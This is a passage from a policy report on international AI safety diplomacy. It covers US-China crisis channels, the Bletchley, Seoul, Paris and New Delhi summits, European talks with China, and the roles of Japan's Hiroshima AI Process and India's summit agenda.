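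Lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries also have a telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Beijing has agreed to several crisis lines but rarely uses them in a crisis.

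In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, but China refused, later saying that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. China said the balloon was a civilian craft blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had announced its presence, and American officials didn't believe it was civilian. An earlier warning from China might have been more convincing.

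This kind of silence can be a deliberate show of anger. It may also reflect how carefully Chinese officials wait for instructions from above. Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass warnings to engineers without first sending them up the political chain. That would help when officials are waiting for instructions, but not when the silence is meant to show anger.

Regular contact might help with both. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. IST staff had visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control as a shared risk, according to IST's *Ahead of Beijing*.

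Godek and Elmgren model their forum on a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers met under the agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. But even these well-established meetings can stop when the governments quarrel. Beijing cancelled them, along with other talks, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

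Governments may keep sending written notifications after they stop talking, because the receiver can read one without agreeing to talk. When Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches. China gave the United States advance notice before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Chinese government may therefore be more willing to send a warning about its own AI accident than to answer an American call about one.

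## How do European governments bring Asian powers into safety talks?

European governments bring Asian powers into AI safety talks mainly by inviting them to summits. At the first summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union signed the same declaration. European governments also talk directly with China, Japan and India, but those talks have produced little on AI safety.

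### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited China against the wishes of some in his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies on them, though each country could choose its own. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls this a landmark agreement, while ministers told the UK Parliament that it was an initial one. Both descriptions seem fair, since the declaration was the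 first text on the dangers of frontier AI that both the US and China signed, but it set no limits on any model and assigned nobody to check compliance.

The next day a smaller group discussed how governments and companies should test frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as participants. Japan is on the list, but China and India are not.

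Britain included China in the general discussion but not in the work on testing. This was understandable, since American companies were unlikely to want Chinese officials to help decide who could examine their unreleased models. But it meant that the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, had agreed on a problem without starting any joint work on it.

### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together. China took part in the ministers' session but signed none of the governments' texts.

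At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration calling for cooperation that would, among other things, "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that Beijing would be unlikely to accept. The same group issued an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which supported cooperation between AI safety institutes. Japan was the only one of the three Asian powers to join either text.

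India joined 26 other countries and the EU in signing a broader text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories promised to work out shared risk thresholds, as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported. Such a threshold is a level of danger that governments would consider unacceptable without safeguards. For example, they might decide that a model has crossed it if the model lets untrained people complete most of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus.

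China's reasons for not joining the ministerial statement are less clear, because Chinese scientists had signed a list of red lines in Beijing only two months earlier. Chinese officials may not have wanted to help set thresholds that Western safety institutes would then measure.

A Chinese company did sign something in Seoul. Sixteen developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents it as the first time that companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had made such a promise together. Each company agreed to:

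- decide which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, and at what level;
- explain how it would keep its models below that level;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris.

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The original group did not include Alibaba or DeepSeek, which make China's most widely used open-weight models, or any Japanese or Indian company.

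The third promise is stricter than anything the governments signed, because it could require a company to abandon a product. But each company sets its own level, and the commitments are voluntary. By the Paris summit most of the large American developers had published a framework, while Zhipu does not seem to have.

### Paris, February 2025

France shifted the focus away from safety. It called its meeting the AI Action Summit, where the first had been the AI Safety Summit, and India co-chaired it. According to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants came from over 100 countries and wanted to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides. The statement lists safety as one of several desirable qualities of AI, along with others such as openness and inclusiveness. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*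 reports that France also used the summit to attract investors and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the declaration at the 2025 summit in Paris. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* names China, India and Japan among them. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

The American and British governments had almost opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, according to DW (2025). A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

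Britain's objection was consistent with what it had wanted since Bletchley. But the refusal also put Britain on Trump's side three weeks after he took office, so Chinese or Indian diplomats could reasonably have suspected another motive.

| Text | US | UK | EU | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
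| Seoul statement on safety science, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Japan supported all five of these texts, but the first is the only one that both the United States and China supported. China withheld its support when the texts became more specific about testing and thresholds, and the United States withdrew its support when they moved on to access and sustainability.

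The shift towards opportunity helped dialogue in some ways. Many governments in Asia and Africa care more about getting access to AI than about controlling the most advanced models, which their companies don't build. India could co-chair the Paris summit on that basis, and it hosted the next one. But the broader agenda did not bring wider agreement in Paris, and it left less time for the dangers that had persuaded Britain to invite China.

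### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The report has continued even though the summits no longer focus on safety. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, a full one in January 2025 and another in February 2026.

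Stephen Clare, the lead writer of the 2026 edition, told China Daily that the original idea was to build "a shared evidence base" for governments, which had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical facts.

Each government participating in the International AI Safety Report nominates one representative to its advisory panel. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Panel members give technical feedback on drafts but do not write the report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to that edition and had full discretion over its content.

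Bengio's writers can ignore a government's objection, but the governments haven't endorsed the findings, and the report recommends no policies. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A single delegation can hold up a sentence for hours, but all the governments then find it harder to reject the result.

When scientists disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes each position. The January 2025 edition, for instance, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A panel member who thinks the idea is science fiction can therefore accept the paragraph, but a government can also quote whichever opinion it prefers.

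China, Japan and India all nominated panel members for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States had backed the previous edition, but Bengio confirmed that it did not back this one. The number of participating countries fell from 30 to 29.

The American withdrawal probably did little harm to the science, because American researchers can still contribute and American companies still publish test results. It matters more for dialogue, because an American and a Chinese nominee used to comment on the same drafts and could learn which claims the other found unconvincing. The Chinese nominee now comments without an American counterpart. Washington can also dismiss the findings more easily, even though they mostly concern American companies.

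China's participation is encouraging but only modest evidence of what the Chinese government believes, because nominating a scientist requires little of the government. China also prefers the UN as a forum, and now that the UN has set up its own scientific panel on AI, China may come to care less about a report that began in Britain.

### Britain's talks with China

Britain has the most specific European channel to China on AI. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited London in February 2025, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on AI and other subjects, according to CBBC's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*. Three months later, their officials met in Beijing for a dialogue on AI alone.

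Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired the meeting with Chris Jones, who ran the British Foreign Office's international science and technology department. Officials also came from the Chinese internet regulator and three Chinese economic and technology ministries, and from the British departments for technology and trade. The group was well suited to discussing safety, and judging by job title, Sun was a better match for the subject than the regional specialist who had led the Chinese side in Geneva.

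According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and the UK supported further exchanges and agreed to coordinate on global AI governance, carry out a UN agreement on digital technology and help developing countries. The ministry mentioned "safe" development but not testing or incidents.

A second round does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026, though there were opportunities for one. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, and the UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) describes an agreement to keep talking openly where the two countries disagree. *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a new round of regular dialogues that year and to resume high-level security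 talks.

The British and Chinese foreign ministers held their strategic dialogue in June 2026. *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI once, in a list of fields in which Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper wanted more cooperation. The reported remarks of Wang, her Chinese counterpart, do not mention AI.

Cooper was more specific in Shenzhen the next day. She told a business group that growing cooperation on technology and AI was one of the main reasons for her visit, Birbeck (2026) reports in *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit*. She also argued for international standards on AI safety and security, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*. Chinese companies were a sensible audience because they decide how to test their models, but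 they can't agree to a standard on China's behalf.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and promised continuity towards China. When the new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, met Wang in Manila that month, they discussed trade, climate change, the Middle East and Taiwan. Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026) does not mention AI. British officials may have raised it, but if so, the Chinese side evidently didn't think it worth reporting.

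Britain and China then quarrelled publicly about AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that China was highly likely to use AI often for hacking by 2028. On 4 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of trying to suppress Chinese AI. She warned that this would damage British credibility "in global cooperation on AI safety governance", as quoted in Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

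A month later, the head of another British intelligence agency, Blaise Metreweli of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for AI crisis hotlines with China in a speech in Doha on 5 December. She also urged AI companies to allow independent tests before release because "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

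MI6's chief had no agreement to announce, as Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) points out. But her support for talks with China is still useful. Spy chiefs rarely speak in public, and Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) treats her speech as unusual. A minister who proposes a hotline to Beijing can now tell critics that MI6 wants one too.

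### France and the European Union

France and China have a joint text on AI, which the American and Chinese governments lack. Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued the declaration on AI and global governance during Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024. In it, they supported safe and trustworthy AI in general terms, and each country invited the other to its AI conference.

France's invitation was probably the most useful part. Nine months later, China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit and signed the statement there, though the summit paid less attention to safety.

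The EU itself talks to China through the High-Level Digital Dialogue, which began in 2020. The second round, in Beijing in September 2023, covered AI, data rules and product safety, and there is little public sign of another since. When EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing for a summit in July 2025, their only joint statement was about climate change.

Advisory bodies have continued to hold meetings that resemble Track 2 talks. In September 2026 representatives of European employers, unions and civil society held a round table with their Chinese counterparts in Hangzhou. Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese business representative, said that no country could manage the risks of AI alone or close its borders to them. Miao Wei, a former Chinese industry minister, wanted police forces to work together against AI-related crime. Participants also discussed workers who lose their jobs to AI, according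 to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026) (roughly, "China and the EU seek more secure technological development").

Chinese state media would like more cooperation with Europe on AI. *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), published in Beijing Review, argues that, without a unified global framework, the only question is where and how Europe and China should cooperate. This is a bit optimistic, because the EU and China are also arguing about export controls and a large trade imbalance. In June 2026 they set up a new consultation mechanism with four working groups, but it was for trade and investment (Ng, 2026, *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*).

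European governments have friendlier relations with Japan and India than with China, and their work together is more technical. The EU and Japan have had a Digital Partnership since 2022. Ministers held a meeting of the partnership in Tokyo in May 2025, and the agenda included AI, chips, quantum computing and undersea cables.

The EU-India Trade and Technology Council met in New Delhi in February 2025. There, the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission and the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, agreed to exchange information on open research questions about trustworthy AI. EU and Indian leaders met again in January 2026, but the main result was a trade agreement.

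Britain's work with India has produced a more tangible result, an observatory that uses AI to track supplies of critical minerals, though this has little to do with AI safety. The two countries launched it during Cooper's visit in June 2026, and India promised £1.2 million for a campus to support it.

### Can Europe act as a go-between?

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for European politicians' claim that their countries are a bridge between the United States and China. It may have made it easier for Biden and Xi to agree, two weeks later, to hold the talks on AI that took place in Geneva. But American and Chinese officials were already preparing the leaders' meeting, and no public evidence shows that a European government arranged the agreement.

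The 2026 dialogue between the US and China is evidence against the idea that European governments bring Asian powers into safety talks. American and Chinese officials set it up directly during trade negotiations in New York, and European governments had no visible role. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported the plan as foreign news. A week later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the Americans, but he did not suggest a role for Europe.

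Europe has few frontier developers, which is a common objection to giving it a role in safety talks. France has Mistral AI, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. European governments therefore can't promise that the leading models will be safer, but they could still mediate between other countries. Norway hosted secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 1993 without having a stake in the territory.

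Trust is a bigger problem. A go-between is most useful when it can tell each side things that side would not believe from its rival. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models, so it could in principle assure Chinese officials that a model's safeguards work. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and Mao's remarks in November suggest that Beijing would not treat the institute as neutral. The EU is more distant from Washington, but it is in a trade dispute with China.

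Switzerland has fewer of these difficulties. It belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, and Geneva hosted the first US–China talks on AI and the private meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027. But a good venue doesn't settle a disagreement. In the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France, and then all 193 UN members met in Geneva, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the US and China were moving further apart.

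The EU does not have to be neutral to collect incident reports from both American and Chinese companies. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports could be a useful backup if the American or Chinese government stopped answering an incident channel between them, because European officials might still know about an accident involving either country's models. However, confidentiality rules would limit what the officials could pass on, and companies might never report incidents involving models they use only internally.

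The next opportunity is Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States, China, Japan, India and the EU are all members, so Britain does not have to decide whether to invite China. In a December 2026 interview with Phoenix TV, Britain's ambassador to China said that Britain very much hoped to work with China on AI safety during the presidency. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI. Britain may therefore have more success with a narrow proposal, such as a common form for reporting incidents, than with another declaration.

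## What part does Japan play?

Japan's main contribution to the talks is the Hiroshima AI Process, which has produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and a system for companies to report how they follow it. More than 60 countries and regions support the process, including the United States and India, but not China. Japan's AI Safety Institute works with similar bodies in Western countries, South Korea and Singapore. There is little public sign that Japan and China discuss AI safety with each other.

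### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By December they had agreed on a framework with two main parts, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Diplomacy*. The guiding principles are short statements for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct is only for organisations that develop it, and sets out 11 actions in more detail. Among other things, developers should:

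- test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, or models that copy themselves;
- look for misuse and incidents after release;
- publish what their models can do and what people should not use them for;
- share information about incidents with governments and other companies;
- protect their models from theft.

The G7 published the code two days before the Bletchley summit opened, so its members had agreed on what to ask of developers before they discussed the subject with China. Under the code, developers should not build systems in ways that undermine democratic values, a provision the Chinese government would probably dislike.

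In May 2024 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments inside and outside the G7 that support the Hiroshima AI Process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members (CFISS, *Shaping Global AI Governance*). Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined in 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025). By March 2026 the group had 66 members.

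The ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* lists Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, as members. The phrase about democratic values evidently didn't stop them from joining, so it may not be what keeps China out. Chinese officials may not want to sign up to rules that the G7 wrote without them.

Governments can join easily because they only have to endorse the spirit of the process. When the group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, about half the members came, and nine sent ministers or officials of similar rank (the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, 2026). They announced a plan of voluntary activities for the next year, which are useful but require very little of the members. Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to run workshops on the reporting system. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media regulator and a preparatory school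 will study how the system fits with national rules, according to the ministry's summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (roughly, "Overview of the Friends Group Action Plan 2026").

### What do company reports disclose?

The OECD has run the reporting system since February 2025. Companies answer questions about each of the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and the first round eventually produced 25. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), so the system covers the makers of the strongest public models.

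The main weakness is that the questions concern policies and practices, so a company can answer them all truthfully without publishing any test results. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a company's network, and it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. In its report, the developer could write that outside experts test its models for cyber risks and that senior managers review the results before release. Readers would learn that a procedure exists and who is responsible for it, but not that the model succeeded 12 times, whether the managers delayed the release, or whether the safeguards they added worked.

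Nobody has to confirm the companies' answers either. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. It also says companies should ideally update their reports every year, which is slow when they release new models every few months. The OECD concluded in September 2025 that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure, but it relied on the developers' own reports.

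Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises proposed improvements, such as tighter questions that would make the reports easier to compare, and clearer evidence that companies do what they say they intend to. Clearer evidence would help rival governments most. A Chinese official has no particular reason to believe an American company's report, but would have more reason if an independent auditor had checked it.

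Even unaudited reports have some value. If a company writes that it tells the government about serious incidents and then hides one, its critics can quote the report. Employees who want to raise a problem can quote it too.

Participation seems to have stalled after the first round. On 4 May 2026, CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 organisations with published reports. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). By then, more than 50 companies had promised to complete it. This will probably increase the number of reports, but reports on how small firms use AI, such as an insurer's chatbot, won't reveal much about the dangers of frontier AI.

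### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Its job is to help the government with evaluation methods and standards, connect Japanese companies and researchers who work on AI safety, and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. It has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

J-AISI defines AI safety broadly to include fairness, privacy and transparency. Its publications therefore range from a guide to finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them to a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it also released a free evaluation tool, which it hoped would make Japan's approach more concrete in discussions with other institutes.

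The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares this with about 60 at the American centre, CAISI, and about 200 at Britain's institute. In December 2025 the government decided to double J-AISI's staff immediately, but the institute reported in March 2026 that a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay made hiring difficult. J-AISI also answers to many parts of the government, with twelve ministries and agencies and five other organisations taking part in its work, and it says that this makes it hard to respond quickly.

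More staff would matter because Japan has depended on others to test the most capable models. In March 2026 J-AISI wrote that the American and British institutes were evaluating models with private companies and that Japan needed to explore such cooperation. It was about to start building facilities for independent evaluations. J-AISI had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but a memorandum doesn't necessarily give testers early access to a model.

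J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is one of the main people who represent Japan abroad. She spent much of her career at IBM Japan and is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Her deputies include Satoshi Sekine, who specialises in language processing. At the OECD, the Japanese deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, has promoted the Hiroshima reports. Tomoaki Shimada, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, closed the Tokyo meeting in March. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has also spoken about AI at international meetings, usually by video.

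### Talks with the United States

Japan and the United States signed a technology agreement in October 2025 that included cooperation between J-AISI and CAISI on measurement and standards. J-AISI's report for the following months lists the United States among the countries with which it exchanged views, but describes no project that only the two institutes ran. Both institutes also belong to a ten-member international network that carries out joint tests.

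The Japanese government laboratory NICT and the American non-profit MITRE are due to hold a competition in Virginia on 16 and 17 December 2026 to find weaknesses in AI agents, beginning with one that handles email (日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026), roughly, "NICT and MITRE to hold a contest to find weaknesses in AI agents").

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have made cooperation with American developers more urgent for Japan, as it did for Bessent. In June 2026 the Japanese government released a draft revision of its AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. The draft called for the government to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on misuse, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

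Japan has no public role in the US–China dialogue. Takaichi and Trump spoke after Xi's visit to Washington in September, and The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues* (2026) reports that they agreed to work together on matters concerning China, including economic security. The article does not mention AI. If China used the planned incident channel to warn the United States about a runaway AI agent, Japanese officials would depend on the Americans to pass the warning on.

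Japan is willing to sign AI agreements without the United States, though. On 9 November 2026 it joined eight other governments and nine companies in signing a declaration that France had organised. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima process as part of its foundation but is stricter in places. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training, and the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google did not.

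Japan, France, Britain and Canada were the only G7 members to sign the Paris declaration, so the group may find it harder to agree on specific safety measures than it did on the voluntary code in 2023. Its digital ministers were still discussing frontier AI in October, and the chair's statement raised the possibility of a specialist high-level group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, roughly "G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety").

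### Talks with India and other Asian countries

Japan and India began an AI initiative in August 2025, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Tokyo. It covers language models, training and support for start-ups, so it focuses more on developing AI than on preventing serious harm.

The Hiroshima process gives Japan and India another reason to meet. During India's AI summit in February 2026, Japan's communications ministry, the OECD and the Indian technology company Infosys hosted a session on company reporting, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. In a video message to the summit, Takaichi announced the March meeting in Tokyo. J-AISI staff spoke at the summit and met other institutes there, but J-AISI does not list India among its main meeting partners for that year.

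J-AISI's work with South Korea and Singapore is more technical. Thirty Japanese and Korean researchers and engineers met on 8 and 9 October 2026 for their institutes' first joint workshop. The Korean side presented methods for attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text (春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, roughly, "Japanese and Korean AI safety bodies hold their first joint technical meeting"). In January J-AISI took Japanese security companies to a similar exercise in Singapore.

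In the rest of South-East Asia, Japan mostly offers training and research. J-AISI helps run a course with a cybersecurity centre that Japan shares with the regional organisation ASEAN. Sony's research company has tested language models for the region with AI Singapore, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative*. Governments with few AI specialists may value this help more than another declaration, and officials who have trained together will find it easier to call each other when something goes wrong.

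### Is there any contact with China?

Japan and China have attended the same AI summits, and both chose experts for the International AI Safety Report. But neither government appears to have announced a bilateral dialogue on AI safety. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, and J-AISI does not name it as a meeting partner. IDAIS would be the most obvious forum for scientists from the two countries, but nobody from a Japanese institution signed its first four statements.

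There may be more contact than this suggests. Japanese and Chinese researchers meet at academic conferences, and officials could hold talks without announcing them, especially while relations are bad.

Relations between China and Japan have been bad since November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japan to use force. China discouraged travel and restricted exports to Japan. It even postponed a meeting of Chinese, Japanese and South Korean culture ministers, so a new dialogue on a subject as sensitive as AI would have had little chance.

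In October 2026 Takaichi called China an "important neighbor" and proposed more communication on "common challenges", which could include AI. Chinese experts quoted in *Takaichi calls China 'important neighbor' but hypes 'regional' tensions* (Shen, 2026) considered the speech another provocation. The next month Takaichi went to Shenzhen for the APEC summit and left without formal talks with Xi, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

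The dispute probably isn't the original reason for the lack of talks. Japan and China had no prominent AI safety dialogue in 2023 or 2024 either, when Britain, France and the United States were starting to discuss AI with China. Japanese officials may have thought that the G7 and the summits were enough, or preferred to let the United States deal with China.

The gap matters more for emergencies than for testing. J-AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without the Chinese government's help. But if a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Japanese port's computers, Japanese officials would need somebody in China who could explain what had happened and stop the agent.

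Japan and China might begin talks on AI safety through their computer emergency teams, which have had a cooperation arrangement with South Korea's team since 2011. The teams already exchange technical details of cyberattacks, so they could probably describe an intrusion by an AI system to each other. But they couldn't decide whether their governments should believe the intrusion was an accident.

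### Can Japan link Western and Asian approaches?

Japan is well placed to link Western countries with much of Asia. The Friends Group includes India and most of the larger South-East Asian countries, few of which helped write the original code. Japan also prefers voluntary rules, so governments that don't want to copy the EU's AI Act can easily join the process.

Japan does not act as a go-between for the West and China, which has far more influence over frontier AI than any other Asian country. A go-between has to be able to talk to both sides, and Takaichi has had trouble arranging a meeting with Xi. In September the United States reportedly tried to mediate for Japan, when Trump urged Xi to repair relations (Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*). Britain is better placed for this, because its AI Security Institute keeps it in touch with both the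 Americans and the Chinese, according to Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026).

Takaichi could change this by hosting an AI summit. She told the French-organised meeting in November that Japan wanted to host one soon. She named loss of control as one of the dangers that made international cooperation essential, but she also linked that cooperation to a "free and open Indo-Pacific" (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)), a Japanese foreign policy idea that Beijing sees as directed against China. China would take part only if her government invited it, as Sunak did in 2023, and Chinese officials agreed to come.

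## What part does India play?

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. Bletchley Park was the only earlier summit in the series whose declaration both countries endorsed. But the New Delhi declaration requires almost nothing of them, and the word "safety" does not appear in it.

India also has an AI safety institute, though so far it mainly supports research projects and does not appear to have published tests of frontier models.

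### How India set the agenda

New Delhi was the first city in a developing country to host one of these summits. About 600,000 people attended, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's AI development programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was one of the lead organisers. He gave three goals in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms.

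The organisers set up seven working groups, which they called chakras. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others with subjects such as skills, science and energy use.

It is hard to say how much of the summit concerned safety. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired the safety group. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said more than 60% of events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. The share that dealt with preventing serious harm must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

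Ravindran's co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan, and no companies took part in the group. He recalled no disagreement about the substance of the work, since all three countries wanted to avoid regulation that would stifle the use of AI. The group produced a note on the issues a national AI policy should address and a plan for a Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tests and good practices.

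Twenty-two countries endorsed the note. Ravindran said that almost none of them would have done so if it had contained instructions for them. The Commons did not get enough money to develop its own tests, so it will collect tests that others have made. In June, four months after the summit, the Commons had still not opened.

### What governments and companies signed

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United States, China, Japan and Britain, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, so a few presumably joined late.

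Governments that disagree on so much could all sign the text because it is very mild. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not mention loss of control or testing before release. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm.

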